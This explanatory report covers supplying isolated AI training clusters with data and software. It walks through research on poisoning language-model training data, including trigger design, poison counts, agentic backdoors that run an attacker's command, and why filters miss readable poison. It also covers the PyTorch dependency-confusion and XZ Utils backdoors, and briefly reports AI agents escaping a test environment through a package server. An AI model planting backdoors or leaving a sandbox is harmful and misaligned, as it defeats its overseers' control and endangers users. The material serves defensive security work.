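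Encryption alone does not reliably detect changes. With the methods most disks use, an altered sector decrypts into nonsense without warning. The laboratory should compute its hashes before encrypting the data and check them after decrypting it.

A chain of custody is a record of who held each drive, when, and where. Staff note the serial numbers, close the case with numbered seals and sign at every handover. If the laboratory has already signed a hash list, the courier cannot change the data without being detected, so the record mainly protects against attacks that leave the hashes unchanged. Somebody could copy an unencrypted drive during the journey, or replace it with an identical-looking one whose firmware attacks the machine that reads it.

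OpenAI took more elaborate precautions when it delivered model weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In May 2025, a company representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Staff installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU.

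The briefcases and guards make more sense as protection against theft than as a way around limited bandwidth. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one drive and would take about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second.

Vox reported that scientists first used the system for general research, and that Venado moved to a secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on August 28 that o3 was running on Venado after a move to a classified network earlier that year. If both of Vox's dates are right, the weights were on the machine before it joined the secure network. A training laboratory could also load its first few petabytes before isolating a new cluster, when large transfers are easier. But isolating the cluster would not remove anything harmful already on it,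 so staff would have to check the whole system when they isolate it.

### New crawls, licensed data and live websites

A cluster that trains new models needs newer web data as its existing data ages. Common Crawl reports that its monthly crawls from January to August 2026 ranged from about 345 to 398 tebibytes uncompressed. Importing all the compressed raw pages would occupy a 10 gigabit link for most of a day each month, but importing about 420 gigabytes of filtered text would take less than six minutes. The August crawl included 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, a third of the total. A laboratory could cut the import further by taking only those pages, but it would miss changes to older pages.

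Monthly batches can also include deletion requests. Common Crawl publishes a list of legal opt-out requests from publishers. A laboratory that honours these requests has to import the list, then find and remove the pages inside the cluster. It can do this if it keeps the web address with each document, but many token files omit the address.

Licensed data suits batch import even better, because a publisher's archive or a film library has a known owner who can sign a hash list and deliver encrypted drives on an agreed date. Licensed data can also fill gaps in the public crawl. Common Crawl truncates files at five mebibytes, and before March 2025 it truncated them at one mebibyte, so some long documents in older crawls are incomplete.

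Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is scored, is harder to supply because many tasks involve searching the web, and a model may request a page that nobody predicted. According to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026), OpenAI's models train on the company's cached web, where they can also practise using web applications. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the company will keep live access off until it has developed stronger security measures.

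A cache works well for questions with stable answers. It can also improve training, because every attempt at a task uses the same pages and researchers can repeat a run exactly. It works less well when the answer changes daily or the page is missing. OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT*, a help page for a similar consumer feature, recommends cached search for stable research but not for work that needs real-time information or a guarantee that a particular page is available. ChatGPT users can upload missing material themselves. Staff at an isolated cluster could similarly add missing pages to the next batch, but the list of requests is outbound data and could contain secrets.

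More frequent batches would keep the cache fresher. Ten gigabytes of news pages take eight seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second, so a laboratory could import them every hour if its checks were automatic. But each batch would give attackers another chance to get something malicious in, and hourly imports would leave no time for human review.

Batch imports, however frequent, cannot support tasks in which the model changes something on a real website, such as booking a flight or posting a message, because the model has to send data out and wait for an answer. The laboratory can instead run copies of such sites inside the cluster, with invented customers and flights. These copies are programs with databases and dozens of outside components, so the laboratory has to import them as software.

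## Poisoned training documents and the 250-document experiment

A laboratory can import a web crawl unaltered and still train on pages that somebody wrote to harm its model. Security researchers call planting such pages data poisoning. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd word, and then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so the model can pass them all.

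### Getting poison into a dataset

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two cheap ways to change it.

Split-view poisoning works on image datasets, such as LAION-5B, that list web addresses instead of containing the pictures. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. In 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60. In a simulation on their own computers, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of its images, and a model trained on the altered dataset misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases.

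Frontrunning targets sites that anyone can edit and that publish regular snapshots. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. About a third of reversions took longer than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia's articles, although account bans and limits on editing would have lowered the figure. They made no edits to test this. They also searched two image datasets for signs of split-view poisoning and found none.

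A hash list stops split-view poisoning if the dataset's publisher computed the hashes from the original files, because a replacement image will not match. But it also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

A hash list does not protect against frontrunning. The publisher computes the hashes after the malicious edit, so the poisoned article passes every later check and reaches the cluster unchanged.

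Delaying a snapshot's release works better. Carlini and colleagues calculated that editors revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. They proposed holding each snapshot for a while, then applying trusted editors' corrections before release. A laboratory could do the same in its staging area, but it would have to fetch the corrections, because later edits don't change a snapshot that has already been taken.

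### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million tokens of poison, so larger models seemed harder to attack. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption and found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

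The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest size trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, for 72 models in total.

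Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in 50, the text has a perplexity of 50. The team gave each trained model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

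The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

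The pattern also held for a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. It held again in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a base model into an assistant. The attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison.

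Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of backdoors and did not test whether they survive realistic safety training, so the experiment does not show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial chatbot. Anthropic adds in its account of the work that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce flawed code or bypass safety rules. The team also put its documents directly into the training data, so no filter could have removed them. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting material into the dataset, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

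### Import checks and poisoned text

Sherman (2025) argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, that standard security practice covers many risks to AI data, but not poisoning. Access controls and encryption keep outsiders from reading or changing data that a laboratory already holds. They don't help if the data was already poisoned when it arrived, so Sherman recommends filtering it. The report also cites the US National Security Agency's May 2025 announcement of joint government guidance on AI data security.

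The usual import checks leave large gaps:

| Check | What it could stop | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | Text that quotes a known malicious command or address | Gibberish and false claims, which contain no malware |
| Format check | Broken or mislabelled files | Any poison written as valid text |
| Hash list | Files that changed after the publisher hashed them | Poison that was already there |
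| Source reputation | Pages on unknown or disreputable sites | Malicious edits to Wikipedia, comments on respected sites, and trusted domains that have changed hands |
| Statistical or model-based filter | Much of the gibberish | Much of the poison written in normal prose |

The gibberish from the 2025 experiment would be fairly easy to filter out. A page that is mostly random tokens would probably fail FineWeb's English-language filter, for example. Readable poison is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 ordinary ones. Most filters found none of the poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, and a perfect filter scores 1.

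Knowing about the attack may not be enough to stop it either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports tests of six data-level defences, some of them tuned by a defender who knew the exact method and target, and concludes that poisoning can survive such defences. The draft SL5 standard requires all outside data to be screened, which would currently depend on tools like these.

A laboratory could instead have a language model rewrite every document before training. This resembles content disarm and reconstruction, and it has the same weakness. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

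Another possible check is to train a small test model on each new batch and see whether it misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where this would fail. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

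Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists give the model examples without the name Michael to contrast with those that include it. If every example mentioned Michael, the model could not learn whether the name matters. A batch could therefore pass when tested alone but become harmful when the laboratory mixes it with clean data already in the cluster. The experiments covered fine-tuning and a small image classifier, so they do not show that the effect occurs in pretraining.

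A drop in the model's general quality would be an unreliable warning too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε of their training data grew. The damage roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and its training. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do to measure this general damage. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would probably cause too little of this damage to notice.

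### Finding 250 documents among ten billion

Suppose a corpus contains ten billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean documents. Even if it catches all the poison, it will send about ten million clean documents to human reviewers along with the 250. The chance that a flagged document is poisoned is

250 ÷ 10,000,250 ≈ 0.0025%,

or one in 40,000. At 30 seconds per document, the review would take about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work for one person. The reviewers would also have to recognise the poison when they saw it, after tens of thousands of harmless pages.

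For pretraining data, the laboratory can avoid the review by deleting everything the filter flags. A false-alarm rate too high for human review is tolerable here because deletion would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, although the loss might fall heavily on unusual material such as computer code or text in rare languages.

The number of poisoned documents that the filter misses then matters most. A filter that catches 70% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 75, fewer than the 100 that failed in the 2025 experiment. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. If the attacker plants 10,000, the filter would have to catch more than 99% of them to leave fewer than 100. And 100 is not a safe limit in general, because other backdoors may need fewer documents.

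A filter that examines the whole corpus can also look for features that documents share, because poisoned documents must have something in common for the model to learn from them. A strange word that appears in 250 documents, always followed by nonsense, is easy to find by counting. A trigger made of common words would be much harder to find this way, since it would appear in many harmless documents. *TraceGuard* (2026) similarly looks for shared features in images with captions, and it suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations. It can still delete harmless data from a clean corpus, and attackers may adapt to it.

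### Would the backdoor survive later training?

The further training that a developer gives a base model before release may remove a simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate fell to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 50 to 100 examples were enough to greatly weaken the attack in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the team knew which behaviour to train away, and a laboratory usually would not. More general training can also work. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and then deactivated it with clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

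Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a much more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the training data. Three stages of clean training then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was ordinary prose, such as forum answers and technical notes, that described the trigger and the action as normal practice. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

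When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on capability tests, so those tests would not have exposed them.

That attack used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the rate fell to 1.4%. The evidence so far suggests that later training greatly weakens backdoors from small amounts of poison, but a laboratory can't rely on later training against an attacker who can plant hundreds of thousands of documents.

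Laboratories that import outside model weights should be even more cautious, because whoever made the weights controlled all the training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), researchers started with agents whose backdoors worked every time. Further clean fine-tuning cut the success rate to 7% to 20%. When the researchers strengthened the backdoors beforehand to resist such training, 22% to 76% of attacks still succeeded after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

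### Do attackers need to know the filters?

AI companies rarely publish their filtering methods, so an attacker cannot be sure which pages will reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how much this uncertainty costs an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 crawled pages, then simulated adding poison and ran the results through a public filtering pipeline. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the injected comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Overall,

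0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

of attempts would succeed. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which automated posting could plausibly manage.

An attacker who posted widely enough would not need to know the filters. But Graf and colleagues did not post on real websites, many of which block automated comments, and a laboratory's private filters might be stricter than the public ones. A laboratory could also remove comment sections, which would close this route but lose some useful discussion. Keeping filters secret makes poisoning harder, but it is weak protection on its own.

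### Can poison do more than produce gibberish?

The agent experiment shows that poisoned pretraining data can make an agent take a harmful action, which was still uncertain in 2025. But the action was always the same command, and Hu and colleagues did not show that an attacker could plant subtler behaviour, such as adding a different security flaw to each program the agent writes.

Poisoning seems to work less well for changing a model's opinions. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, this raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that malicious commands succeeded more often in larger models. The two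 teams studied different behaviours and measured them differently, so neither trend is a sound basis for predicting what would happen in a frontier model many times larger.

Anthropic nevertheless thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. An isolated laboratory keeps this advantage only if it stores the exact corpus with each document's web address and regularly imports new detection tools. If it finds poison after training, it may have to retrain the model.

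Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because this works whatever triggers the backdoor. Their backdoor would fail anyway inside an isolated cluster, where the agent could not reach the attacker's server, but it could succeed after release, when customers run the model on internet-connected computers.

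## Installing PyTorch from offline repositories

Pretraining data arrives in a few huge deliveries, but training software consists of many smaller files that depend on one another. Most AI researchers train models with PyTorch, an open-source library. On a connected computer, they install it with one command to pip, Python's standard installer, which identifies PyTorch's dependencies, downloads everything from PyPI and installs it within minutes. On an isolated cluster, the command fails at its first network request, so somebody has to choose and download the files elsewhere and carry them in.

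### The packages behind one command

PyTorch 2.15.0 came out on October 28, 2026. PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026) lists 14 direct dependencies, the packages it needs to run. One of them, cuda-toolkit, brings in ten more, all parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its graphics processors. The dependencies require at least three other packages, for a total of about 28 including PyTorch itself.

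A few packages account for most of the size. The PyTorch file for an ordinary Linux server is 539 megabytes. Recent versions of two NVIDIA libraries, cuDNN for neural-network operations and cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, are about 504 and 405 megabytes. The other 25 packages probably bring the total to a little under 3 gigabytes, which a 10 gigabit link could carry in under three seconds. A full research environment might contain 200 packages, but most of the additions would be small.

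### Resolving and locking the versions

The technician starts on the low side by resolving the dependencies, choosing one version of each package so that every package's requirements are met. PyTorch requires exactly version 9.26.0.51 of cuDNN but allows any version of sympy, an algebra package, from 1.13.3 onwards. Two technicians who resolve the same list a week apart can therefore get different package versions.

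A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version and hash of every package. For Python 3.13 on an x86-64 Linux server, the PyTorch entry would give version 2.15.0 and a SHA-256 hash that begins 241fea2b. Anyone who installs from the lock file later gets the same files or an error.

The machine that resolves the dependencies should match the cluster, because PyTorch 2.15.0 comes as 28 files for different combinations of Python version, operating system and processor. On a Mac, pip by default downloads a 139 megabyte file that cannot use NVIDIA's chips. Pip can download files for another system, but it still checks some conditions against the computer it is running on, so a matching machine or container is safer.

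The technician then downloads the packages and has pip check each one against the lock file. Most packages come as wheels, but some come only as source code, and pip may run code from a source package even when only downloading it. The technician should tell pip to accept only wheels, and build the few source-only packages on a disposable machine in the staging area.

The hashes cannot show how PyTorch's developers built the files, and PyTorch uploaded this release to PyPI without provenance attestations. Staff in the staging area scan the packages and install them on a test machine with its network switched off. The laboratory then signs the lock file.

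On the high side, staff verify the signature and load the wheels into an internal package index. A small laboratory can instead put them in a shared folder and tell pip to ignore all indexes. Pip should run in hash-checking mode, which rejects any package that is missing from the lock file or whose hash doesn't match the one listed there. The cluster also needs a recent enough NVIDIA driver, which pip does not install. Staff then test the installation with a short training run on one graphics processor.

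The laboratory has to repeat this work often. PyTorch moved from quarterly releases to one every two months in 2026, and each release may require new versions of NVIDIA's libraries.

### Copying all of PyPI or part of it

A laboratory could instead import the whole index and let researchers choose which packages to install. In March 2026, PyPI held 736,344 packages in 8.2 million versions (piwheels, *PyPI stats 2026*, 2026). Its files took up about 215 gigabytes in 2015 (Stufft, *Current PyPI storage requirements?*, 2015). They reached 21.0 terabytes by May 2024 and have since grown to 43.6 terabytes, which would fit on three 20-terabyte drives or take 9.7 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second.

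A full mirror saves researchers from waiting for a package that nobody thought to import. It also reduces the need to send lists of wanted packages out of the cluster. But the laboratory cannot review the full mirror for malicious packages. PyPI receives 10,000 or more files each day, and reviewing them at only 30 seconds each would take over 83 hours.

Bandersnatch, an open-source program for mirroring PyPI, can copy a smaller part of it by letting an administrator select packages by name, from a list of requirements, or by operating system and Python version. Choosing only one version of Python on x86-64 Linux would reduce PyTorch 2.15.0 from 9.0 gigabytes to 539 megabytes.

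Other filters can break a PyTorch installation. Bandersnatch's *Mirror filtering* cautions that keeping only the latest releases can leave requirements unmet. NVIDIA's *cuDNN runtime libraries* (2026) lists 17 releases between August 2025 and May 2026, or one every 17 days on average. A mirror that kept only the latest three would typically drop the cuDNN version PyTorch needs after about seven weeks, before the next PyTorch release. A limit on each project's total size would be worse. Bandersnatch's example limit is one gigabyte, and PyTorch's files on PyPI already totalled 155.5 gigabytes in May 2024.

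Conda, an alternative to pip, also installs software that is not written in Python, such as compilers. PyTorch's developers stopped publishing conda packages after version 2.5, so conda users usually get PyTorch from conda-forge, a community project that compiles it from source. The conda-forge files have different hashes from those on PyPI, and the laboratory has to trust a different group of builders. Anyone who mirrors part of conda-forge also has to generate a new index, or conda will list packages that the mirror does not contain.

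Laboratories select container images individually because they don't need a full copy of a public registry, and Docker Hub alone has millions of repositories. The conda and container figures below are rough estimates.

| Source | Full copy | Needed for this job |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 43.6 TB | About 28 packages, just under 3 GB |
| conda-forge | Tens of thousands of packages, most in many versions | Perhaps 100 packages, several gigabytes |
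| Container registries | Impractical | One PyTorch image, around 10 GB |

For training runs that matter, a locked subset is the better choice, since staff can list and test everything in it. A laboratory can keep a wider selection of a few thousand packages for experiments and leave out versions published in the last few days. Several open-source tools can help:

| Tool | Use | Place in an offline installation |
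|---|---|---|
| bandersnatch | Copies all or part of PyPI | Runs outside; an ordinary web server inside serves the files |
| devpi | Runs a private Python package index | Inside, with fetching from the internet turned off |
| Pulp | Manages Python, Linux and container repositories and keeps earlier versions of each | One server outside exports changes and another inside imports them |
| skopeo | Copies container images between registries and disks | Both sides |
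| Harbor | Stores and scans container images | Inside |
| Zarf | Packs an application's images and settings into one archive | Packs outside and unpacks inside |

### NVIDIA's instructions for containers

Many clusters run training jobs in containers and use Kubernetes to start and supervise the containers across many machines. NVIDIA sells Mission Control, a product for managing AI clusters. NVIDIA's *Overview and prerequisites* tells customers to assume that their site is air-gapped unless they have confirmed that it has internet access.

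NVIDIA's *Installation Overview* lists three extra phases for an offline installation. Staff download everything on a connected machine, load it into a private registry inside the isolated environment, and redirect the cluster's requests to that registry.

The download starts from a manifest, a text file that lists the required container images, Helm charts (installation recipes for Kubernetes) and other files. The version of July 31, 2026 is 11 kilobytes, according to NVIDIA's *NMC Air-gapped Manifest* (2026). A tool called nmc-airgap reads the manifest, downloads the items and bundles them with a list of SHA-256 hashes. Some components have their own download scripts. One script, for a component that diagnoses and repairs faulty hardware, fetches about 130 gigabytes, over 40 times as much as the PyTorch packages. NVIDIA's *Downloading NMC Artifacts with nmc-airgap and Helper Scripts* recommends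 running this script on a machine with the same processor type and operating system version as the cluster's main server.

The manifest has to be complete. The tool does not automatically find any further images listed in a Helm chart's settings, as NVIDIA's *Known limitations (NMC 2.3)* explains. If staff forget one, they may not find out until Kubernetes tries to start the missing container, and then they have to make another transfer.

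After the bundle crosses the boundary, the tool recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list inside the bundle. This detects accidental damage, but an attacker who changed a file could also change the list, so the laboratory should sign the list before the bundle leaves the staging area. NVIDIA's *Pre-Deployment Checklist* tells customers to check an installation disc image with MD5. Researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so it offers weaker protection against deliberate tampering than SHA-256.

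Staff then use skopeo to copy the images into the private registry, which the customer must already have set up. The example script in NVIDIA's *Importing Artifacts into the Air-Gapped Environment* removes the original registry's name from each image's path. If two registries each held an image called team/tool:1.0, the second one copied would replace the first under that name in the private registry. Staff can avoid this by keeping the registry name in the path. They can also refer to each image by its digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents, because anyone who can write to a registry can point a label such as "1.0" at a different image.

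NVIDIA's charts still refer to the outside registries, so the administrator configures every machine to pull images from the private registry instead. *Configuring Registry Mirroring* lists six registries to redirect. NVIDIA has not tested this configuration, supports it only for x86 images and advises against using it in production. The lack of Arm support is a serious gap because NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems contain Arm processors.

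One of the examples also keeps NVIDIA's public registry as a fallback for images that the private one lacks. The fallback fails on a fully isolated machine, but it could fetch an unchecked image from the internet if the machine is behind a badly configured firewall. An administrator should therefore remove the fallback.

Other vendors use much the same sequence. DataStax's *Install Mission Control in an airgap environment*, which covers an unrelated product with the same name, describes using a tool called Hauler to pack the images and charts into one archive and load them into a private registry.

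### What breaks without the internet

Some packages install correctly but try to download files on first use. A tokenizer may fetch its vocabulary, and an image library may fetch pretrained weights. Containers can have the same problem. In *Enterprise nucleus within air-gapped network*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described a server that tried to fetch example files from the internet at startup. When the attempt failed, one of its containers apparently kept crashing and restarting.

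The lock file does not list these downloads, so the best way to find them is to run a training job on the disconnected test machine and log every connection it attempts. Staff can then fetch the missing files separately. Cloudera's *Prerequisites for downloading and uploading Model artifacts in air-gapped environment*, for example, lists separate tools for getting model files from Hugging Face and NVIDIA. The test job should use the same features as real training, because some features need software that the Python packages do not include. PyTorch's option for speeding up a model by compiling it usually needs a C compiler.

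Another common failure comes from using the wrong compiled variant of PyTorch. Each variant contains machine code for a particular version of CUDA and particular generations of graphics processor. Version 2.14 was the last with ready-made files for CUDA 12, according to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026). The files for CUDA 13 do not support NVIDIA's Volta processors or older ones, so a laboratory with V100s has to stay on 2.14 or compile PyTorch itself. Even a complete PyPI mirror may lack the right files, because PyTorch publishes some variants only on its own download site. PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)* announced that the CUDA 12 files for version 2.11 would be available only there.

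Commercial software may also need to contact a licence server. The laboratory has to obtain licence files in advance or run a licence server inside the isolated environment, and renew the licences before they expire. NVIDIA tells customers to provide other supporting services there too, such as the login system that one Mission Control component uses.

A private registry proves its identity with a certificate, usually issued by the laboratory's own certificate authority. New machines and containers do not recognise that authority, so they refuse the connection. Administrators sometimes turn certificate checks off, which would let an attacker on the internal network impersonate the registry. NVIDIA's instructions are to add the authority's certificate to each machine's trusted list instead.

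Certificate checks also depend on the clock, which computers normally correct over the internet. A typical quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or ten minutes a year. Kerberos, a widely used login system, by default rejects logins when two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes, which could happen after about six months. A machine that loses its clock setting may reject every certificate as not yet valid. The laboratory needs its own time server inside the isolated network, perhaps with a satellite receiver.

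Withdrawn releases are harder to notice because they still work. NVIDIA withdrew, or "yanked", cuDNN 9.25.0.15 from PyPI and recommended 9.25.1.1 instead. According to the release's PyPI page, pip ignores a yanked release unless someone requests that exact version. Pip would therefore still install 9.25.0.15 from a lock file that pins it. An offline mirror also keeps listing the release as current until someone imports the updated index.

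The same delay applies when PyPI deletes a malicious package. Many mirroring setups add new files without removing old ones, so the malicious copy can stay inside for years. Each transfer should include a list of withdrawn and deleted releases. Staff then remove those releases from the mirror and use the lock files to find which environments contain them.

### The PyTorch nightly incident

In a dependency confusion attack, an installer fetches a public package because it has the same name as a package the user meant to get from another source. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed how well this worked by uploading packages with names that Apple, Microsoft and other companies used internally. Some of the companies' computers installed them.

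PyTorch's nightly builds, experimental versions that the developers publish daily, suffered the same attack in December 2022. The builds needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers hosted on their own index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name, and pip gave PyPI precedence, so it installed the attacker's version (PyTorch, 2022). Anyone who used pip to install the Linux nightly build between December 25 and December 30 received the malicious package, but the stable releases were not affected.

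The malicious code ran when a program imported the package. It collected SSH keys (files that let a user log in to other machines), environment variables, which often contain passwords, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It then sent them out in encrypted queries to DNS, the system that finds the address for a name such as a website's. Firewalls often let these queries through. Physical isolation would have stopped the leak, but a logical gap might not have if the cluster's internal name server forwarded unfamiliar names to the internet.

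PyTorch's developers removed the affected builds, renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI so that nobody else could claim it. In version 2.10, PyTorch renamed the dependency to triton, and version 2.15.0 lists a package by that name as a dependency.

Pip still generally gives no index priority. It combines the packages from every index it is configured to use and usually picks the highest version number, so an attacker can get a malicious package installed by giving it the same name as the real one and a version number like 99. PEP 708, a 2023 proposal, would make installers reject a name that appears on several indexes unless those indexes confirm that it is the same project. Pip had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

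Other tools are stricter. Uv, a newer Python installer, searches indexes in order and by default stops at the first one that has the package. Conda has a strict mode that works similarly. PyTorch has also changed its instructions, and the commands in its 2026 notices name only PyTorch's own index, so pip never searches PyPI.

For an isolated laboratory, the main danger moves to the machine that resolves the dependencies. Researchers inside may have only one index, but the technician outside often uses several. A technician who made a lock file on December 27, 2022 could have recorded the hash of the malicious torchtriton, which would have passed every later hash check. Newer lock file formats can record which index supplied each package. A reviewer who compares those entries with a list of expected sources might notice the mistake.

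A laboratory that writes its own packages should also stop anyone from importing public packages with the same names. By default, devpi ignores PyPI packages whose names already exist in a private index.

### Offline mirrors and connected proxies

An offline mirror contains only what somebody has carried in. A connected proxy looks the same to a researcher, but it fetches any package it lacks from the internet. Devpi and Harbor can work either way, so the only difference may be a setting and a network connection. An administrator who wants an offline mirror should remove the server's route to the internet as well as change the setting, because an attacker who takes over the server can change the setting back.

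The proxy is much more convenient because researchers get new packages within seconds and fixes as soon as publishers release them. But the proxy has to accept requests from the protected machines and send its own to the internet, so it connects the two networks even if no training machine has direct internet access.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that AI agents had left a test environment through its internal package server. A shared server with outside access is part of the security boundary, even if it only distributes packages, and a laboratory should secure it as carefully as any other gateway.

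A laboratory can keep much of the convenience of the connected proxy by running it in the staging area, where technicians use it to collect packages. Approved files then cross a one-way link to an offline mirror, which is all the training machines can reach. Researchers who need a package the mirror lacks must ask a person for it and wait for the next transfer.

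## What provenance checks would have made of the XZ Utils backdoor

The hashes in a lock file offer no protection if the publisher put malicious code in the official release, as a maintainer of XZ Utils did in 2024. XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools, and its library, liblzma, is part of almost every Linux system, including those that run training clusters.

Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils in 2021 and gradually became one of its two maintainers. Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor, on February 24, 2024, and version 5.6.1 on March 9. The backdoor let an attacker run commands on a server through SSH, the standard remote-login system, without logging in (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*). In an isolated cluster, the attacker would also have needed a way to reach the SSH servers,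 such as an accomplice inside.

The attacker had split the backdoor in two. The malicious code was in the project's public source repository, compressed and disguised as test files. The trigger, an extra line in a build file called build-to-host.m4, was only in the release archive, the package of source code that Linux distributions download. That line started a script that put the hidden code into the library during compilation. The script did this only on x86-64 Linux, and only during builds of Debian or RPM packages, the two main Linux package formats.

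Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor by chance after noticing that SSH logins on a test version of Debian used too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) disclosed the discovery on March 29, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. Few distributions had adopted the backdoored versions by then, most of them only in pre-release editions.

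### Checks that the release would have passed

A hash check would have passed, because users downloaded exactly the archive that the maintainer published. The maintainer's signature was also valid. In *Re*, a reply to Freund, Liguori (2024) pointed out that the attacker clearly had the signing key and advised against trusting even older archives from the project's website.

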